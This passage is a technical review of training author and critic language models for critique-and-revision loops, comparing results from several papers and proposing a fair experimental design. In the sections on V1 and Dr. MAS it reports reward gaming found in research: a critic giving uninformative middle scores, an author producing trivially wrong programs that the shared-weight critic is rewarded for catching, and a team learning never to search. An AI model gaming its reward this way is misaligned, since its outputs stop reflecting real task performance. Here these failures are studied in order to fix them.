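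The three methods shared some training data. The direct method used the same reasoning examples as Critique-RL, and SCoRe also used the same critiques and revisions. It is less clear whether they received similar amounts of training. The critic was trained for 500 steps in each of its two stages, but the paper gives neither steps nor computing time for the two author-only methods. It also reports the critic's best results without saying whether it does the same for the author-only methods.

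Given these gaps, the 1.9-point lead over SCoRe is weak evidence for training the critic. Different amounts of training or tuning could explain it. The scores also don't reflect each method's practical advantage. The critic can work with other authors, while SCoRe requires a developer to run only one model.

### Why the two papers point in different directions

The most important difference between the papers is what "training the author" means. Estornell and colleagues trained the author on discussions with a critic, then tested it in discussions. The directly trained author in the other paper never practiced revision and had no chance to revise. With SCoRe, which includes practice in revision, most of the critic's advantage disappeared. On this reading, the two papers conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

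The critics were also trained differently. Estornell and colleagues' ACC-Collab critic learned from preference pairs based on the outcome of the discussion. Critique-RL also rewards its critic directly for correct verdicts. The author in Critique-RL had already learned to follow critiques, whereas the ACC-Collab critic worked with an untrained author.

The tasks may matter too. In BoolQ, the answer is in a passage that the author can read, so training can improve its drafts without a critic. On competition mathematics, a second model that finds the faulty step may contribute more. Task differences can't be the whole explanation, because the trained critic also led on average for Mistral in the ACC-Collab experiment, even though the questions and training method were the same.

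### A later comparison on web pages

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to build interactive web pages, which a program tests by operating them in a browser. The critic sees the requirements and the code but not the test results. WebRise scores pages by averaging three measures of working behavior, and WebGen-Bench by the share of functional checks they pass, with half credit for partial success.

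| Training and test | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, first draft | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Untrained, with critique and revision | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Author trained on drafts, first draft | 36.9 | 23.0 |
| Author trained on drafts and revisions, no critic | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Critic trained, author fixed | 33.8 | 28.5 |

On WebRise, training the author was clearly better. On WebGen-Bench, the trained critic beat both trained authors, but training the critic still made the loop 2.6 points worse than leaving it untrained.

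The author did well on WebRise partly because its training reward came from the same kind of browser test, with the same three measures. Training on drafts raised its WebRise score by 6.7 points but left its WebGen-Bench score about the same. On WebGen-Bench, adding an untrained critic and a revision raised the score far more than either way of training the author.

Meng and colleagues gave the two author-training methods the same starting model, training tasks and budget of generated outputs. They trained the critic with an adaptation of Critique-RL and report using the same starting model and kind of task, but they don't say whether the budget was the same. They tested the trained authors without a critic, so this experiment again doesn't include a trained author in a loop with an untrained critic.

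In a separate test that comes closer to crossing the roles, Meng and colleagues took three checkpoints from a run that trained author and critic together and tried every pairing of author and critic. Results improved when either role came from a later checkpoint, whichever checkpoint filled the other role. But the roles shared one set of weights, so a later critic also had more practice at building pages, and the test doesn't establish that practice as a critic made it better.

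### What a fair comparison would require

A fair experiment would put every trained role into the same loop. It would need at least these five combinations:

| Author | Critic | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | Untrained | Baseline |
| Trained on the task without critiques | Untrained | Effect of general skill |
| Hardened | Untrained | Effect of hardening plus any general skill |
| Untrained | Trained | Effect of the critic |
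| Hardened | Trained | Overlap between the two remedies |

The second row matters most for isolating the effect of hardening. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on single answers, and this ordinary practice at the task removed most of its net loss from revision. An experiment that compared a hardened author only with an untrained one would count that reduction as an effect of hardening.

The authors should then revise the same set of drafts, so that differences in drafting can't affect the result. Each right draft would come once with a false critique and once with only a request to revise. The damage caused by the critique is the difference:

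damage from the critique = damage with a false critique − damage with no critique

Suppose the author trained for general skill ruins 8% of correct drafts without a critique and 40% with a false one, a difference of 32 points. If the hardened author ruins 5% and 15%, a difference of 10 points, then hardening has cut the damage from false critiques by 22 points. An author that stopped revising would also do well on this test, so the experiment needs a second test, with wrong drafts and valid critiques, to show whether the hardened author still fixes errors.

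Existing studies use parts of this design. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) measures a critic's contribution by running the same pipeline without it and subtracting the result. In the writing experiment by Kim and colleagues, which varied only the feedback, a generic critique raised the score by 1.01 points, hardly more than revising with no critique. A trained critic has to beat both the generic critique and revision without one before researchers can attribute its gain to its comments on the particular draft.

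Giving every author the same fixed set of drafts isolates the effect of the critique, but an author may handle other models' work differently from its own. A second test on each author's own drafts is therefore needed to show whether the effect holds in practice. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned one model on pairs of wrong and right answers. It corrected 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, nearly matching the 60.6% corrected by a model trained with SCoRe. But when the models revised their own programs on HumanEval, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

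The false critiques should include ones that real critics wrote about correct work, and some should come from a critic not used in training. Otherwise the author might learn to recognize one critic's style. The trained critic needs a similar test with an author it didn't train with.

Equal training budgets for authors and critics have to count the outputs generated during training as well as the model updates. Rewarding a critic for the author's revisions can take a lot of computing. In Meng and colleagues' full method, for example, one training task usually takes three drafts, three critiques and nine revisions. Researchers could instead give each role the same computing time, provided they put as much effort into tuning one as the other. They should also repeat the training several times, because the best methods differ by only one or two points and the resist-only 70B authors varied widely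 from run to run.

Finally, the comparison needs both easy and hard tasks, because a single benchmark could favor one role simply through the author's base accuracy.

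## Training author and critic together

A critic trained for one author can become less useful as that author changes. If the author makes fewer errors but the critic's false-objection rate stays the same, the critic's precision falls. The author may also learn to carry out advice that was once too hard for it. Joint training is meant to keep the two matched as they change.

Researchers train author and critic together in several ways. In alternating training, they freeze one model while they update the other, then swap, as in ACC-Collab. In simultaneous training, they update two separate models from the same runs of the review loop. A single model can also play both roles under different instructions, and every update then changes both author and critic.

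### Alternating training on writing tasks

Kim and colleagues alternate the two roles on creative writing and research reports, with Qwen3-8B as both author and critic. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the author revises the draft once for each critique. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the task, draft, critique and revision and gives one score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The score is based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the author followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task.

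The judge compares each revision with its draft without seeing the critique, and DPO trains the author on 2,000 pairs in which the judge preferred the revision. The author's input in this step contains only the task, so the author learns to write the improved version straight away but does not practice accepting or rejecting criticism.

The table shows how the author scored on WritingBench and how many of the expected key points its research reports covered.

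| Source of the revisions that trained the author | WritingBench | Key points covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting author) | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b critic | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| Trained 8B critic, one stage | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| 8B critic, three alternating rounds | 76.72 | 76.14% |

The last two rows are for two ways of training both roles, each using a total of 6,000 tasks for the critic and 6,000 pairs for the author. Alternating between the roles scores 0.76 points higher on WritingBench than training each role once. This difference is about a sixth of the full gain of 4.39 points. The scores vary by only 0.12 to 0.14 points when the same trained author writes a new set of texts, but they could vary more between training runs.

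Kim and colleagues also tested the trained critic with the untrained author. Its critiques raised the score from 72.33 to 75.11, almost twice the gain from gpt-oss-120b's critiques. Shuffling the same critiques among the drafts made them less useful than no critique at all, so the benefit came from what the critic said about each particular draft. The comparison didn't include an untrained 8B critic, so it's unclear how much training improved this one.

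Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic needs to be matched to its author. They trained three critics from the same checkpoint, each for a different author, and used each to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B reached 75.96 with the critic tailored to it, 75.08 with the one tailored to Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with the one tailored to Llama-3.2-3B. Even the last produced almost two thirds of the matched critic's gain, but both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120b. The mismatched critics were tailored to different models, though, and a critic tailored to an earlier version of the same author may be a closer match.

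Language models did all the scoring in these tables. As a check on the reward, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the revisions with the same instructions. It agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a best critique for 89.5% of the tasks, counting shared ties as agreement, and on 77.9% of the pairs that both models ranked. Three people also compared texts for 50 tasks without knowing their source. By majority vote, they preferred the text from alternating training on 36 tasks and the text from one-stage training on 5, and called 8 a tie. This preference is much clearer than a 0.76-point difference would suggest.

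None of this measures false objections. The critic's instructions ask for feedback on every draft and don't let it accept one.

### Passing credit back to each role

When a loop ends with a right answer, it isn't obvious which step deserves the credit. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave an early solution. It split the author's work between two models, one to draft and one to revise, with a critic between them. All three started as Llama-3.1-8B.

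For each training question, the loop produces three drafts, three critiques of each draft and three revisions after each critique, for 27 revisions in all. A correct revision scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. A critique's score is the average of its three revisions' scores, so a critique followed by two correct revisions scores 0.67. A draft's score is the average of its three critiques' scores. Anything that scores above 0.5 is a good example for its role, and anything else is a bad one. Supervised fine-tuning trains all three models on the good examples, and DPO then trains the critic and the revising model on pairs of good and bad examples.

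MALT credits a step for the results that follow it, whether or not the step was right. A wrong draft counts as good if the later models usually repair it, and so does a false objection if the revising model usually ignores it. Like other methods that reward outcomes, MALT therefore penalizes only the false objections that do harm.

Motwani and colleagues also replaced each trained model in turn with its untrained version. Every result in the table is a majority vote over three runs of the loop.

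| Trained models | Grade-school problems | Commonsense questions | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.00% | 79.00% | 53.50% |
| Critic and revising model | 87.00% | 78.75% | 54.25% |
| Drafting and revising models | 85.75% | 76.75% | 54.50% |
| Drafting model and critic | 86.25% | 75.50% | 55.25% |
| All three | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |

Leaving either the critic or the revising model untrained lowered scores by an average of 4.1 points, and leaving the drafting model untrained lowered them by 3.1. More surprisingly, on the first two question sets, no loop with two trained models beat the fully untrained loop. If that result is real, the trained models had come to depend on one another, and training only some of the roles did not help or did harm. It would also conflict with the arithmetic, in which training either role helps by itself. But the scores for the untrained and fully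 trained loops have standard deviations of 1.5 to 4 points, so the pattern could be partly noise.

The gains also depended on voting. In single runs, MALT scored 52.25% on MATH, compared with 51.75% for the untrained loop, and it scored slightly below that loop on grade-school problems. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to occasional hallucinations in the trained models, which voting filters out.

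Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, assign credit differently with their method, DPSDP. They run the loop once, then go back to each step and sample eight alternatives. Drafts and revisions earn credit only for being right, so a wrong draft gets none even if it can be fixed. A critique earns credit if a revision based on it is right. DPO then trains the author on pairs of drafts and pairs of revisions, and the critic on pairs of critiques. All the samples come from the models as they were before this training, so neither role adapts to the other's progress.

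Before DPSDP, the two models learn to imitate critiques and revisions from larger models. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved only if at least three of the author's five successive answers are right.

| Base model and training | First answer | Vote over five answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Ministral-8B, imitation | 55.4% | 57.2% |
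| Ministral-8B, imitation and DPSDP | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation and DPSDP | 55.8% | 58.4% |

For both models, review lowered the score before training and raised it afterwards. Imitation alone turned the loss into a gain. Voting alone doesn't explain the final improvement, because a vote over five independent first answers from the trained author scored only 59.2% for Ministral and 55.2% for Llama.

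In a smaller experiment with Llama, Yuan and Xie trained the steps one at a time. After they trained the author's revisions, the vote scored 54.2%. Training the critic as well brought it to 54.0%, and then training first drafts brought it back to 54.2%. Training everything at once gave 55.2%. A 0.2-point change is one problem, so training the critic made no visible difference once the author had learned to revise. They didn't try training the critic before the author's revisions, which might have shown most of the gain coming from the critic.

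A comparison in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much the author could still gain from more accurate verdicts. Yuan and Xie trained another Ministral author to revise after being told truthfully whether its last answer was right, with no explanation. Its MATH score rose by 6.2 points over five answers, not much more than the 5.0 points with the trained critic. On grade-school problems, the gains were 3.7 points with truthful verdicts and 1.3 with the critic. The author got nearly 90% of those problems right at the first attempt, so the critic had many more chances to reject a correct answer.

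### An agent that practices with its critic

*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains both the author and the critic for agents that work through many steps. Its method, CGI, uses Llama-3-8B for each role. At every step, the author proposes several actions. The critic assesses how much each would contribute to the task and whether it is possible and efficient, then suggests improvements. The author then chooses what to do.

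CGI first trains the critic to imitate critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution. It then trains the author with this critic for three rounds, on successful runs and on pairs of critiques and the actions that followed them. The critic isn't updated during those rounds, even though the author is changing.

CGI comes close to a full comparison of the roles. The scores are out of 100.

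| Trained role | Online shopping | Science tasks | Crafting game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither, no critic | 13.49 | 14.48 | 10.00 | 12.65 |
| Critic | 56.80 | 68.51 | 59.00 | 61.44 |
| Author, no critic | 78.21 | 41.42 | 55.00 | 58.21 |
| Both | 76.17 | 78.43 | 68.00 | 74.20 |

Training both the author and the critic worked clearly best on the science tasks and the crafting game, but training only the author did slightly better on shopping. According to the paper, the science training tasks came from that benchmark's test set. If that isn't a mistake in the description, the science scores may be too high.

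The author's practice with critiques mattered more than its general skill. An author that had only imitated expert runs scored 51.66 alone and 62.21 with the trained critic. The untrained author scored 61.44 with that critic, so imitation training raised the author's score by nearly 40 points without the critic but by less than one point with it. After one round of CGI, the author scored 68.50 with the critic. When Yang and colleagues removed the critique-and-action pairs from that round's training data, it scored 50.37, well below the untrained author's 61.44. Training without critiques seems to have taught the author to carry on with its own plan.

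This is a useful warning about hardening, because an author can lose the ability to use advice even when no one has tried to make it resistant. But CGI may make the author too willing to accept advice. The training pairs come only from successful runs, so they seldom include bad advice that the author should reject. Over the three rounds, the share of early actions that the author changed after a critique rose by 8 to 18 points, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues interpret this as better use of the critic, which is plausible given the scores, but they don't test the author with a critic that is wrong.

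### One model in both roles

A single model that acts as both author and critic needs less memory than two models, and practice in one role may help in the other. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a single model performs better than separate ones. Yuan and Xie trained one Ministral model for both roles and it scored 59.6% on MATH, against 63.2% with separate models, but it was 1.3 points ahead on grade-school problems.

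Sharing weights also creates new ways for training to go wrong. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B both to write programs and to judge them. Its critic compares two programs and scores each. The reward depends on how close each score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is to 1 for a correct program or 0 for a wrong one. The scores are used to choose among several finished programs, and the critic doesn't write advice for revising them.

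In the first failure, the critic gave every program a safe middle score. The reward did not discourage this when the critic couldn't tell the programs apart. Suppose one of the two programs is correct. If the reward falls steadily with distance from the truth, scoring both 0.5 always earns 0.5, while a confident guess earns either 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth, so the middle score earns 0 and a confident guess still averages 0.5. The change also removes any incentive for the critic to express real doubt.

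In the second failure, the author began to produce empty or trivially wrong programs, which the critic could easily mark as wrong for a reward. The author received no reward for an empty program, so the critic's reward presumably changed the author's behavior through the weights that the two roles share. Singh and colleagues now train the critic only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so the critic gets no reward when the author produces only wrong programs.

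They also tested whether the critic needs to learn from the author's current work. The version that judged programs from the same training step did better on all three coding benchmarks than the version that judged programs the model had written before training began. This supports keeping the critic up to date more directly than the tailoring test on WritingBench does, because here the outdated examples came from an earlier version of the same author.

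*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to answer science questions and to write procedures for checking the answers. A separate, fixed model applies each procedure to each answer. The researchers feared that optimizing both roles together would be unstable, so in every training step they update the model first on its answers and then on its checking procedures.

Their reward for a checking procedure is one of the few that directly target false objections. The reward equals the share of wrong answers the procedure rejects, but its sign turns negative if the procedure rejects even one right answer. A procedure that rejects one right answer and 90% of the wrong ones gets −0.9, while one that rejects the same right answer and only 10% of the wrong ones gets −0.1. A procedure that accepts everything gets 0. A critic that can't avoid an occasional false objection therefore loses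 less by catching fewer errors, which could produce the timid critic described earlier.

Later in training, He and colleagues use questions without known answers, and treat an answer as right if it passes about 80% of the model's own checks. The author and critic could then agree on the same mistakes, or the critic could repeat one trivial check. An extra reward for varied checking procedures is meant to prevent this.

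### Why a shared baseline destabilizes training

GRPO scores each output against the average reward of its group. The simplest way to apply it to a loop with several models is to use the same average for all of them. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make training unstable, because some models mostly take part in attempts that are going badly.

Suppose a loop makes eight attempts at a problem and six succeed. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A separate revising model works only on the three attempts that drew an objection, and one of those succeeds. If we score each attempt by subtracting the shared average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation, the success gets +0.58 and the two failures get −1.73 each. These three scores average −0.96, so training mostly discourages what the revising model does, even though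 it may have done well on hard cases.

The updates also grow. For a model k, the shared baseline multiplies the expected squared size of an update by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ² are the same quantities over the steps in which model k acts. In the example, the factor is about 2.1. It has no upper limit, and a few very large updates can undo what a model has learned.

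Comparing each model only with itself fixes this. The revising model's own average is 0.33 and its standard deviation is 0.47, so its success scores +1.41 and each failure scores −0.71. These scores average zero, and the factor becomes 1.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a review loop for mathematics problems, in which the critic either accepts a solution or asks for another round. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

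| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author alone, no critic | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Separate models, shared baseline | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Separate models, own baselines | 61.1% | 60.7% |
| One model in both roles, shared baseline | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| One model in both roles, own baselines | 59.0% | 62.3% |

With a shared baseline, joint training was only one or two points better than training the author alone. Using a separate baseline for each role added another two to five points. Separate models were better at the smaller size and a single model was better at the larger, so this experiment doesn't settle whether the author and critic should share a model either.

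A team of three models that answered questions with a search engine failed more severely. With separate 7B models and a shared baseline, the team learned never to search, and its accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 43.8% with separate baselines. A review loop could fail in a similar way if the critic learned never to object. Its false-objection rate would then fall to zero, so a developer who watched only that rate would mistake the failure for success.

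Separate baselines keep the updates at a sensible size, but they don't identify which message helped. A critic that raises a false objection still gets full credit if the loop succeeds anyway. Few methods so far estimate the effect of a single message. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works on multi-agent systems and related topics and found only one that explicitly estimates what a different message would have changed. The resampled critiques in MALT and DPSDP serve much the same purpose.

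### Joint training on an equal budget

Joint training usually uses more training data, model outputs and test-time computation than training one role alone. An experiment can show that joint training is better only if the single role gets the same total budget.

V1 comes closest, comparing a model trained only as an author with one trained as both author and critic. For each training problem, the author-only model wrote eight programs, while the joint model wrote four programs and four judgments. The joint model's first attempts still scored higher, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems and by 8.7 on CodeContests. It also stayed ahead when both models used the same procedure to choose among several programs. Practice as a critic seems to have made the model a better author. But this loop has no revision, so the result doesn't show how an author responds to criticism.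 Singh and colleagues also didn't train a model only as a critic.

Motwani and colleagues compared MALT with a single author fine-tuned on its own successful answers, with three votes at test time. MALT scored about 3 points higher on MATH and commonsense questions and nearly 6 points higher on grade-school problems. However, the author had only supervised fine-tuning and MALT also used DPO, which could explain some of the lead.

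In the other experiments, the budgets differed more. CGI's jointly trained loop beat its trained author by 16 points on average, but that author worked without a critic or the additional proposals and critiques at each step. The author-only models that Feng and colleagues trained also had no second attempt. In ACC-Collab, the trained author had a critic, and training both roles added only half a point over training the author alone. The largest gains from joint training therefore come from experiments in which the author-only version had no review.

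### Damage before and after joint training

Kim and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues, Yuan and Xie, and the CGI paper all report better final results, but none gives false-objection rates from before and after joint training. Motwani and colleagues report that MALT repaired far more answers than it damaged, but they compare MALT with a single model, so the improvement over the untrained loop is unknown.

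In Yuan and Xie's trained Ministral loop on MATH, the first revision repaired 7.8% of all answers and damaged 4.0%. Since 58.2% of the first answers were right, the loop lost about 7% of its right answers and fixed about 19% of its wrong ones. At those rates, review would do net harm above a base accuracy of about 73%. There are no matching counts for the untrained loop, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from less damage.

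The same counts show that training didn't make long loops safe. In Yuan and Xie's figures, repairs exceeded damage in each of the first five revisions, but damage was greater in four of the next five, so their claim that repairs consistently exceed damage doesn't hold after the fifth revision. They sensibly suggest checking accuracy on held-out problems after each round and stopping when it begins to fall.

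CGI's shopping task gives indirect evidence that a review loop can hurt a good author's results. The author trained to imitate expert runs scored 76.12 with no critic, 50.18 when it critiqued its own actions, and 55.65 with GPT-4o as critic. Bad or unusable advice must have spoiled many purchases that would otherwise have gone well. With the trained critic, the same author scored 74.68, so training the critic removed almost all of the harm but didn't make review worthwhile. Three rounds of training the author with that critic raised the score only to 76.17, two points below the author that had trained and worked alone.
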